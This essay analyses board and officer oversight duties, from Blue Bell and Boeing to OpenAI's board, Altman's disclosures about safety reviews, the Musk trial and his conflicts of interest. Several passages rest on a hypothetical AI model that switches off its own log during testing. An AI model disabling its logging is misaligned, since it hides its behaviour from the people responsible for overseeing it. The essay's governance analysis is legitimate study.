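In 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream, recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to a shareholder's complaint, its managers had plenty of warning, because inspectors had found repeated problems at its plants from 2009 onwards and tests had detected listeria in 2013 and 2014. The board's minutes for 2014 did not mention listeria, and their only reference to sanitation was an executive's report in September that a recent outside audit had gone well.

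Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company argued that it followed food regulations and that managers kept the directors up to date on operations generally. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found that this wasn't enough, because it showed only what managers were doing. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* recounts that food safety was "mission critical" for the company. The directors needed their own system for monitoring it, and the court let the suit proceed.

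Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's opinion in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) draws its account of the board from the shareholders' complaint and the company documents behind it, so much of that account remains allegation.

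Boeing had ample safety information internally. The chief engineer oversaw the safety of all its products and reported to the chief executive. Federal regulators flagged twenty safety violations between 2000 and 2020, and Boeing agreed to $12 million in fines as part of a 2015 settlement with them. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, during the MAX's development, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the new software activated and found the result catastrophic.

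This information did not regularly reach the directors because no one on the board was responsible for receiving it. The board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The Audit Committee handled risk in general and received reports from the chief compliance officer, but its yearly updates on compliance risk left out aircraft safety, and it never asked for a presentation on the safety of the 737 MAX. Management chose what safety information to send the board, and most of it was favourable. Kramer Levin notes that when the directors approved the plan for the aircraft, they discussed market share but not what the changes meant for safety. John Briggs, a former director, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

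Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both a missing reporting system and a failure to respond to a warning. The Boeing directors they had sued objected in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had ruled on a partial record. In November 2021, before any trial, the parties settled for a $237.5 million payment to the company and a long list of reforms.

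### A board that heard about safety at every meeting

The reforms gave Boeing a board much closer to what an AI company's critics might ask for. Its Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed safety at every meeting. Managers aimed to tell the directors about significant incidents within 24 hours.

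In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 at about 15,000 feet. Boeing workers repairing rivets had removed four bolts and never put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026. She could not infer bad faith because the directors had received regular reports and seen managers working on the problems in them. She reached the same conclusion about false or mistaken certifications of factory work, even though a 2023 report had told the directors that management's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement".

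More troubling, the ruling means that a summary that leaves out an important detail can both keep directors ignorant and protect them from liability. Boeing's board had learned from compliance reports that regulators had sent the company letters of investigation and other formal notices. The shareholders said these were warnings about Boeing's failure to keep records when workers removed parts, which was also one of the failures behind the missing bolts. But the shareholders did not show that the directors knew what the notices were about, so the court did not count them as warnings.

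Zurn also distinguished legal risk from business risk. Directors must respond to signs that a company is breaking the law, but judges are very reluctant to punish them for misjudging a commercial danger. Factory errors that slow production or need repair usually count as business risks, and much of what worries people about AI models probably does too. If no law forbids selling a model that occasionally switches off its log, a court may treat the decision to launch it as a business judgment.

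That could change as more AI safety practices become legally required. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Directors who knew their company was ignoring its published framework would have a legal problem as well as a technical one. It is less clear whether a judge would also treat a nonprofit's mission, or the conditions OpenAI accepted from Delaware, as law for this purpose.

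### Whether the rules reward not looking

A director can ask few questions and rely on what executives tell her. If she investigates further, she may find a warning that she then has to act on. The shareholders in the second Boeing case filled 95 pages of their complaint with material from the board's own reports, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that directors are safer with fewer reports.

The argument for letting directors rely on reports in good faith is that part-time directors could not oversee a company if they had to verify everything. Skadden (2014) points out that even conscientious directors cannot vouch for the accuracy or completeness of much of the information they use. Few sensible people would take the job if they were personally liable for each mistake in it. But a director who knows that a statement is false cannot rely on it in good faith, and a board that hears nothing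 because it never asked for reports may end up in the position of Blue Bell's board. Zurn refused to treat the volume of Boeing's reporting as evidence of disloyalty, which should reassure directors who want to see more.

This reply is a good reason to let directors rely on executives, but a weaker reason to let them do so without asking obvious questions, because California expects reasonable inquiry from nonprofit directors and still has people willing to serve. Under Delaware law, directors who set up a safety committee, read reassuring reports and ask very little are unlikely to be liable, even though their company may be no better overseen than before.

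### What officers must pass upward

Directors can discover only so much by asking, so executives' own duties matter more. In a January 2023 ruling in a case about McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders alleged that the company's former head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own areas and must deal with serious warnings or report them upward. A chief executive's area is the whole company. Other officers are mainly responsible for their own departments, though a serious enough warning might oblige them to report a problem in another department.

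His reasoning starts from the fact that part-time directors can oversee a company only if its officers tell them what they need to know. This duty to inform has an older basis in agency law, which requires people who act for others to tell them things they would want to know. An officer can therefore breach a duty by staying silent, even when nobody has asked. Officers, like directors, are liable for failed oversight only if they acted in bad faith.

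An executive of OpenAI Group owes the Group this duty to report upward, and would naturally take a warning to the Group's board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may then depend on a Group director to pass the warning on, unless an agreement or company policy requires the executive to inform the committee too.

### Truthful answers and nothing more

Suppose the chief executive in the earlier example knows that the model switched off its log. The directors ask whether the safety tests are finished, and he says yes. They ask whether any result crossed a threshold that would block the release, and he says no. Both answers are true. Nobody asks whether the model did anything strange, and he doesn't mention the log.

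Whether the officer has breached a duty depends mostly on what he was thinking. If he honestly believed the failures were a minor bug, he made a judgment that courts will usually respect. If he hardly considered the matter, he may have been grossly negligent. A charter cannot shield an officer from damages for gross negligence in a suit by the company or on its behalf, although it could shield a director. If he kept quiet because he expected the board to delay the launch, he probably acted in bad faith and breached his duty of loyalty.

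Personal interest would strengthen the case against him. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against a chief executive who had allegedly negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal to raise his pay afterward. An executive rarely has such a clear motive for withholding a safety result. Without an email such as "let's not raise this with the board", a plaintiff would struggle to prove that the executive's silence was deliberate, and his truthful answers would make him look candid.

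The directors probably breached no duty if they had a working system for safety reports. They are not liable merely for leaving their inspection rights unused. But they could have asked the executive an open question, such as whether he knew of anything that might lead a cautious person to delay the launch. He would then have had to lie to conceal the result, which would have been much riskier for him than staying silent.

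### Who could sue

A claim against the chief executive belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only if they first ask the board to act or show that the directors cannot judge the matter fairly. In the 2021 Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against officers for this reason but let the claims against directors continue. The result in the hypothetical is perverse, because the more information the chief executive withheld from the directors, the less they have to fear from a lawsuit and the more likely a judge is to let them decide whether to sue him.

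Directors may not want to sue, because a board can dismiss a chief executive without proving a breach of duty, and dismissal is much quicker than a trial.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue to make its directors weigh the public purpose, but in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group is well above that threshold, but an employee with a few shares could not sue alone.

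Suing the Foundation's own directors is harder, because the Foundation has no shareholders. Delaware's translator provision substitutes a nonprofit's "members" for shareholders. Unless the charter or bylaws define membership differently, section 102 of the Delaware Code treats the people who vote for the directors as the members. If the board chooses its own successors, the directors are therefore the members. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI relied instead on his own donations.

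Delaware's attorney general can sue to enforce a Delaware charity's purpose, and California's supervises charitable assets held in that state, even when the charity was formed elsewhere. Both used their influence over OpenAI in 2025. They can demand documents, and they don't have to work with the executives afterwards. But they have many other charities to supervise and don't attend board meetings, and they usually learn of a problem from a complaint, a news story or the company itself. They are therefore unlikely to know about a problem that the chief executive hasn't disclosed to the board.

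## OpenAI's product launches and safety reviews, 2022–2023

OpenAI's outside directors had broad legal rights to information in 2022, but three of them have since testified that Altman launched ChatGPT without telling the board. Former insiders have also accused him of giving directors and colleagues false accounts of OpenAI's safety reviews. The accusations vary considerably in seriousness and supporting evidence.

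Much of the public evidence comes from the lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, which reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Several former directors and executives testified by recorded deposition. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a podcast interview, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. But these witnesses were recalling conversations from years earlier, and several had fallen out with Altman, ran a competing company or worked for Musk.

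### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that the board had heard nothing beforehand: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment (*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024).

Toner gave the same account under oath in a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Toner concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

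McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. If directors complained soon after the launch, they did not invent the grievance later to justify dismissing Altman. But Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so a cautious reader would also want the board's minutes or emails.

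Toner's lack of surprise suggests that the directors were used to hearing little. Dye's account of disclosure implies that directors in that position can't infer anything from not being told about a particular launch.

The directors accuse Altman of an omission here, not a false statement. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on the podcast, confirms that he withheld information about the launch but did not lie about it. Its writer had asked for clarification on this point.

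OpenAI's main reply came from Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return in November 2023. In The Economist in May 2024, they described ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful OpenAI's models were in conversation, and said it used GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Neither was a director in 2022, and they defended the launch as modest without claiming that anyone had told the board about it.

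Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that in his testimony of 12 May, Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. As they report it, his answer was general and left the directors' account of the launch largely unchallenged.

### Whether the board should have known in advance

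Altman's best defense is that there seemed to be little to report. Developers could already use GPT-3.5, and few people seem to have expected the chatbot to attract much attention. Altman's announcement that day, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, began by inviting people to try talking to it. Boards don't normally approve each new way of using an existing product, and a chief executive who reported every experiment would overwhelm his directors with detail. Anyone who calls the omission outrageous because ChatGPT became famous is judging it with hindsight.

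The directors' best argument is that the ChatGPT launch mattered to their mission because it changed who could use the model. GPT-3.5 was already available, but a free chatbot brought it to people who don't write code. Those people might believe its mistakes, confide in it or find ways to misuse it. A board responsible for ensuring that AI benefits humanity has reason to care about that, even if the underlying model is eight months old. The directors can also argue that Altman should have told them about the launch, which would have taken one short email, without claiming a right to approve it.

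He had sent the board such an email two months earlier, on 1 October 2022. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and that they would discuss it further at the next board meeting. The email became public through the trial, and Willison quotes it. It shows that Altman told directors about at least one planned release. But it also shows that he thought a model with the abilities of GPT-3, which dated from 2020, was worth their time.

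The two releases differed in how easily OpenAI could reverse them. It could not have recalled a model once people had downloaded it, but it could have switched ChatGPT off within minutes. A chief executive might reasonably consult the board about irreversible decisions and make reversible ones alone. That would be a good reason not to ask the board for permission to launch ChatGPT, but a weaker reason not to mention the launch at all.

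On balance, the directors have the stronger argument, though the lapse was less serious than its fame suggests. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* is harshly critical of Altman overall, yet it treats the omission by itself as a serious process failure but not a very big deal. Brockman and Sutskever, the board's other insiders, could also have spoken up, since they presumably knew what the company was about to release.

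### Three features of GPT-4

The disputes about safety reviews involve the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed certain releases. It had no settled method. Lopatto reported that Toner said in her deposition that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. An approval was therefore a matter of the group's judgment. An outside director who could not repeat that judgment at least needed to know whether the group had made it.

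According to a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. DeepLearning.AI summarizes an excerpt from the book in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Hagey relied on insiders, who were not speaking under oath. Toner made the claim more broadly on the podcast, saying Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Altman's general denial of dishonesty presumably covers this episode, but it does not explain the discrepancy.

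Altman may have innocently reported two reviews as finished after hearing that they were going well, or he may have mistaken a lack of objections for approval. The dates on the approvals would help to show which explanation is right. Either mistake would make him careless rather than dishonest. That difference matters a great deal to his reputation but less to a director, who cannot rely on either kind of account of a safety review.

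This accusation is more serious than the one about ChatGPT. It concerns a false statement to the board about safety, at a time when the directors were apparently paying attention to the subject. Better technical training would not have helped them much, because the question was whether an approval existed. Economists call this hard information, and a director could have checked it by asking to see the three approvals, though only if she doubted her chief executive's word enough to ask.

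### The test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI released the model, reportedly without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Altman did not tell the board about this, according to *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the test later became one of the directors' red flags.

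The breach, if there was one, was at least partly Microsoft's. Altman's responsibility depends on when he learned of the test and whether he knew that it had skipped the review. If he found out late, or if OpenAI's staff were still working out what had happened, a short delay in telling the board would be understandable. If he knew and let a board meeting pass without telling the directors, this was a worse omission than not telling them about ChatGPT, because the news would have contradicted what they believed about how releases were reviewed.

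The directors' complaint holds even if the test harmed no one. Microsoft was OpenAI's most important commercial partner and had a role in the joint review, so a test outside that review would have been evidence to directors that the process could fail under commercial pressure. They had almost no way of discovering such a test on their own, because Delaware's inspection right would not have given them Microsoft's records.

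### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The evidence is better for an episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati, then chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said he had not. She said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

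A blog post, *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), mentions screenshots that Sutskever had obtained from Murati about a disagreement between Altman and Kwon over GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board. The screenshots could show what Kwon wrote, but they are less likely to show how Altman understood him. Someone repeating a lawyer's remark that a model "probably" needs no new review can drop the "probably". Altman might also have thought in good faith that an improved version of a model that had already been reviewed did not need another review.

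On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said to Altman that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied that he had heard people say so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The exchange is weak evidence of what Altman told Murati.

Altman allegedly misled Murati, not the board, a detail that retellings of the episode sometimes omit. If he did, the outside directors had evidence that he would misstate a safety requirement to a senior colleague who could check it, and they could reasonably worry that he would do the same to part-time directors who could not. But that is an inference about how he treated the board, and it depends on Murati's account being accurate. She now runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and described her criticism of Altman as entirely about management.

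### From separate episodes to a loss of trust

Neither Toner nor McCauley claims that any one of these incidents justified dismissing Altman. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified to "buckets of concerns" about resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Their case rests on several claims, some of which are easier to defend than others.

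Hardly anyone disputes that directors need reliable information about a company to oversee it. McCauley told the court that the nonprofit board's mandate was to oversee the for-profit company, and directors who were wrong about what OpenAI was releasing could not have fulfilled it.

The argument then holds only if Altman was the main source of that information, as Toner said on the podcast. This is plausible for the outside directors, though two other insiders sat on the board and directors were free to speak to employees. Sutskever eventually came to them with his concerns. The directors therefore depended heavily on Altman, though not completely, and some of that dependence came from their own habit of waiting for him to tell them things.

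They also have to show that he left out or misstated important matters. The omission about ChatGPT is well supported but fairly minor. The claim about GPT-4's features would be serious if true, but it depends on reporting from insiders. The directors had other grievances, including his failure to tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She says Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, he falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed. This time the directors could check the facts without relying on an executive, because McCauley knew what she wanted. A chief executive who misleads directors about one another is also interfering with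 the body that can dismiss him. If the accusation is true, it supports the directors' case better than any of the product episodes.

The next premise is that the incidents form a pattern. Hetzner reported Toner as saying that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for each one. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that directors initially see a 10 per cent chance that their chief executive routinely misleads them, and that each of four incidents is twice as likely if he does. One incident raises that chance to only 18 per cent, but all four raise it to 64 per cent, because the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9.

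That calculation is valid only if the four incidents are independent and nobody selected them for being bad. Directors who already distrust an executive remember his lapses and forget his timely emails. An honest but hurried executive who mishandles one matter in fifty would still mishandle about four in two hundred dealings with his board. The directors can fairly reply that both alleged misstatements about safety reviews erred in the same direction, understating the reviews or overstating the approvals, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way. But a director would be less likely to notice a mistake of that kind, and much less likely to complain about it.

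The weakest premise is that only dismissal would have worked. The board could have required written reports on releases, reprimanded Altman or hired outside lawyers to investigate. Toner said the directors had been trying to improve their processes before autumn 2023, and that they expected Altman to fight them if he learned what they were considering. McCauley was also worried that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". These are reasons to act quickly and discreetly, but they do not really explain why the board could not collect better evidence first. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* argues that the board was right to want Altman gone, but finds it baffling that the directors spent weeks discussing his dismissal and then explained it so little.

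### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, OpenAI's new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It reported to a special board committee led by Taylor and Summers in March 2024. The board then declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and made Altman a director again.

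Some of the findings in OpenAI's published summary favour the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion to dismiss a chief executive, and that their statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, had accurately described their decision and reasons. Taylor told reporters that WilmerHale had also found that the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

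Other findings favour Altman. The firm found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond to their concerns. This criticism seriously weakens the directors' case, because most of the disputes about safety reviews depend on what Altman knew and when. The directors feared that questioning him would warn him, but they could at least have asked an outside lawyer to collect the safety board's approvals before the vote.

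People have read too much into the finding that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", which Taylor repeated in May 2024 in response to Toner's podcast. The finding need not contradict her complaint about inaccurate accounts of safety processes, because directors can object that a chief executive misinformed them about a safety review without thinking that the product was dangerous. For this reason, *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* considers Taylor's response close to a corroboration. That goes a little too far, because Taylor did not concede that Altman had misled anyone, and he and Summers said in The Economist that they did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI.

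The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is similarly imprecise. Many kinds of behaviour justify dismissing a chief executive without requiring it, so the finding is consistent with anything from minor carelessness to fairly serious evasion.

OpenAI published only a summary of the report, a few paragraphs long. The summary does not mention ChatGPT, GPT-4, India or the Deployment Safety Board, and it does not name the witnesses or quote the documents. It includes no finding on whether Altman told the directors that three features had been through review, or on what the legal department had said. WilmerHale may have settled all these questions, since it had access to far more evidence than any outsider. Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep such reports private, including legal privilege and promises to witnesses. But outsiders have to rely for the facts on a summary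 from the company whose chief executive was under review, much as the old board said it had to rely on Altman.

The committee's position also calls for some caution. It hired WilmerHale after Altman had returned and after more than 95 per cent of employees, by Taylor's count, had asked for his reinstatement. A finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis that the new directors had joined the board to end. This is a good reason to want to see the lawyers' evidence, though their conclusions may still be right.

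Taylor and Summers added that, in six months of almost daily contact, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported. Directors learn more from daily contact than from reading a bundle of papers a few times a year, so their view deserves some weight. But it is weak evidence of what he told a different board in 2022. According to the friendly-board theory, a chief executive shares more with directors he expects to leave him in charge, so both boards could be describing him accurately. Altman had also recently lost his job over a lack of candour, which gave him a strong reason to be candid with the new board, at least for a while.

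### An expert's opinion on assumed facts

Molo also asked Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model later turned out to be safe, because AI safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. He said it was just as unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information.

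The opinion is sensible, but it depends mostly on the assumption, since few governance experts would tell a board to tolerate a chief executive who skips safety reviews and lies about it. The assumption also goes further than Murati's testimony as Futurism reports it. She said that Altman had misstated the lawyers' view, which doesn't mean that the model went on sale without a review. Schizer's testimony could not establish what happened, and that was not its purpose.

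He told the jury that he had earned an estimated $300,000 to $375,000 from the case so far and had never testified as an expert before, according to Piedmont Exedra. A large fee is normal for an expert in a case of this size. It is a reason to check his assumptions, but it doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

His most useful point is that a good outcome does not excuse a missing review. The same principle supports Altman's side in the argument about ChatGPT. If a board should judge a decision by what people knew when they made it, it should not treat a minor omission as a major one just because the chatbot later became famous.

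### How the trial ended

The trial did not resolve any of this. Musk claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had helped to fund, and Altman's candor with the board mattered mainly for his credibility. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack that credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no smoking-gun document. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed.

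On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Altman and OpenAI won the case, but the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors, as they alleged.

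Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. An appeal would first have to address whether he sued in time. Even if he won that point and got a new trial, jurors would decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity, which they could do without settling what Altman told his board about GPT-4.

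## Disclosure of executives' conflicts of interest

The directors who dismissed Altman also complained that they knew too little about his private investments. Executives are often the only people at a company who know about such investments, whereas several people usually know about a failed safety test, and any of them might mention it to a director. The board therefore has to ask executives about their investments and rely on them for answers that might call their own judgment into question.

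An executive has a conflict of interest when a decision they make for the company could also benefit them or someone close to them in another way. Conflicts are common and mostly legal. Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator before OpenAI and acquired stakes in hundreds of companies, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal investigation from April 2026.

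A board that knows about a conflict can usually manage it by keeping the executive out of the decision or getting a second opinion on the price. The lawyer and the banker in the earlier example would probably do this better than the professor of machine learning. The difficulty is almost entirely in finding out that the conflict exists. Directors can spot a missing safety test by asking for a list of the tests due this quarter, but they have no comparable list for checking an executive's investments, so they learn less when an executive reports nothing.

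### Questionnaires, registers, recusal and review

Large companies typically start with a yearly questionnaire in which directors and senior executives list their shareholdings, their other jobs and their relatives' interests. The company's lawyers copy the answers into a register of related parties and check new contracts against it. If they find a match, the executive recuses himself from the discussion and the vote. For a big contract, independent directors may also review the terms, sometimes with an outside adviser.

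The board's checks on conflicts of interest depend on executives keeping their questionnaire answers up to date. Suppose a chief executive owns 8 per cent of a chip start-up through a family partnership. In January he has to list any stakes in the company's suppliers, and he truthfully leaves out the start-up because it isn't a supplier. In June his staff begin negotiating to buy its chips. Unless he remembers to update his answer, the lawyers will find no match in the register, nobody will ask him to recuse himself, and the independent directors will never see the contract.

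Disclosure also depends on how the questions are worded. An executive asked only about shareholdings would not have to mention controlling a fund without sharing in its profits, sitting on a company's board without owning its shares, or owing money. The Journal reported that Altman had pledged his start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan, which he uses to invest in other companies.

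Recusal keeps an executive with a conflict of interest out of the vote on a deal, but he may already have suggested it, and his staff know what he wants. Independent reviewers can catch a bad price, but they will not hear about a rival supplier that the lab never met with.

A company can reduce these gaps by giving the executive a list of its suppliers, customers, investors and prospective partners every quarter. He marks each one that he or his family has a stake in, holds a role at or owes money to, and signs the list, so leaving something out would mean making a false statement. The list still has to include companies in early talks, which are easy to miss.

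### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched the Startup Fund at the end of 2021 to back young AI companies. NDTV reported that the fund's $175 million came from OpenAI's partners, such as Microsoft, and that OpenAI was not an investor. By early 2024 the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets. OpenAI marketed it much like a corporate venture arm, but Sam Altman owned it (Reuters, *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*, 2024).

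A venture fund is usually a partnership in which the limited partners supply most of the money and have little say in its investments. The general partner runs the fund and normally takes an annual fee and about a fifth of the profits. Altman raised the money, controlled the general partner and made the investment decisions. Someone in that position ordinarily profits if the fund does well, but a contract can send the general partner's share to another party.

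OpenAI says Altman had no such share. In a statement that Quartz quoted, it called the structure "a temporary arrangement" that involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". If that is right, the gains belonged mainly to the limited partners. OpenAI did not say in the statement who would receive the profits that normally go to a general partner.

Meyer (2024) reported in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* that Toner complained Altman had claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board he owned the fund. According to Keach Hagey's book, the directors found out after one of them overheard a conversation about the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. Outside directors can hardly rely on chance to learn about an executive's conflicts of interest.

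According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*, OpenAI says Altman took legal control only to get the fund running quickly. A filing of 29 March 2024 moved control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. By then the temporary arrangement had lasted more than two years, and Hathaway had been a plausible successor throughout. This makes OpenAI's explanation a bit less convincing, although busy people do put off paperwork when nobody is asking about it.

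The evidence that Altman profited is weak, and OpenAI denies that he did. Whether he should have told the board is a separate question, and Toner's complaint doesn't depend on his having profited. He could have gained indirectly, since whoever runs such a fund chooses which start-ups get its money and an association with OpenAI, and he had investments across the industry. But accusing him of this would require evidence about particular investments.

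Whether Altman had to disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund depends partly on what the board had asked him. If OpenAI's form asked only about financial interests, and he had none in the fund, as OpenAI says, he could have left it out and answered truthfully. But officers also have a general duty to tell the board what it would want to know. Most directors would want to know that their chief executive legally owned a fund that carried the company's name and held money from the company's largest partner. He probably should have told them even if no form required it, though it would be much harder to hold him liable for staying silent.

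Directors could not properly judge Altman's independence without knowing about the fund, even if he made no money from it. OpenAI's rules barred directors with a financial stake from some votes, and the board had to decide which directors the rules covered. The directors might well have accepted the arrangement if Altman had explained it in 2021. Because he did not, he in effect made the decision for them, and this is the strongest part of their complaint.

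Statements about equity in OpenAI raise a similar difficulty. Altman has no direct stake in the company, but OpenAI publicly disclosed in a 2023 description of its structure that he had a small indirect one through a Y Combinator fund. Still, a director who hears only "no equity" has little reason to ask about indirect holdings.

### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* gives their values at the end of 2025. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. The next largest were $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Altman had already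 sold his Reddit shares, which were worth more than $600 million on the day the company went public in 2024.

The conflicts differ greatly in size. The chip maker Cerebras has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. If dealings with OpenAI raised the value of each company by a tenth, he would gain about $170 million from Helion and $320,000 from Cerebras. A register that records only whether an interest exists would not show this difference.

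Molo argued that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations for OpenAI's content partnership with Reddit in May 2024. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms, that he had other people in the room with him, and that this was a "standard corporate recusal". An executive who is recused normally leaves the room, but by his own account Altman helped to negotiate the terms that the board approved. The directors could check those terms, but they were less able to judge what a different negotiator might have got for OpenAI. Altman's Reddit shareholding was public by then, so the board did not need him to reveal it.

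Helion, in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021, is the more important case. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with the company, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed a first agreement on future electricity supplies in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

In 2026, according to the Journal's sources, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025, and increased his stake on paper from $1.7 billion to around $10 billion. Employees who considered the request doubted that the technology would work. Helion publishes no research and had missed its 2024 target of producing more electricity than it consumed. Directors would have struggled to judge the technology themselves,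 and Altman knew Helion better than anyone else at OpenAI.

The Journal reported that some employees avoided the Slack channel for discussing the investment because they feared their comments might come up in court. If employees are afraid to criticise a deal the chief executive wants, the board loses one of its few other sources of information about it, even if the chief executive is recused from the decision.

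OpenAI declined to invest in Helion, which suggests that its controls had some effect. But it agreed to a deal for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion has cited that deal to investors while raising money at a $15 billion valuation. Altman, who had chaired Helion's board, left it in March 2026, saying it was difficult to be on both boards as the companies explored working together at significant scale.

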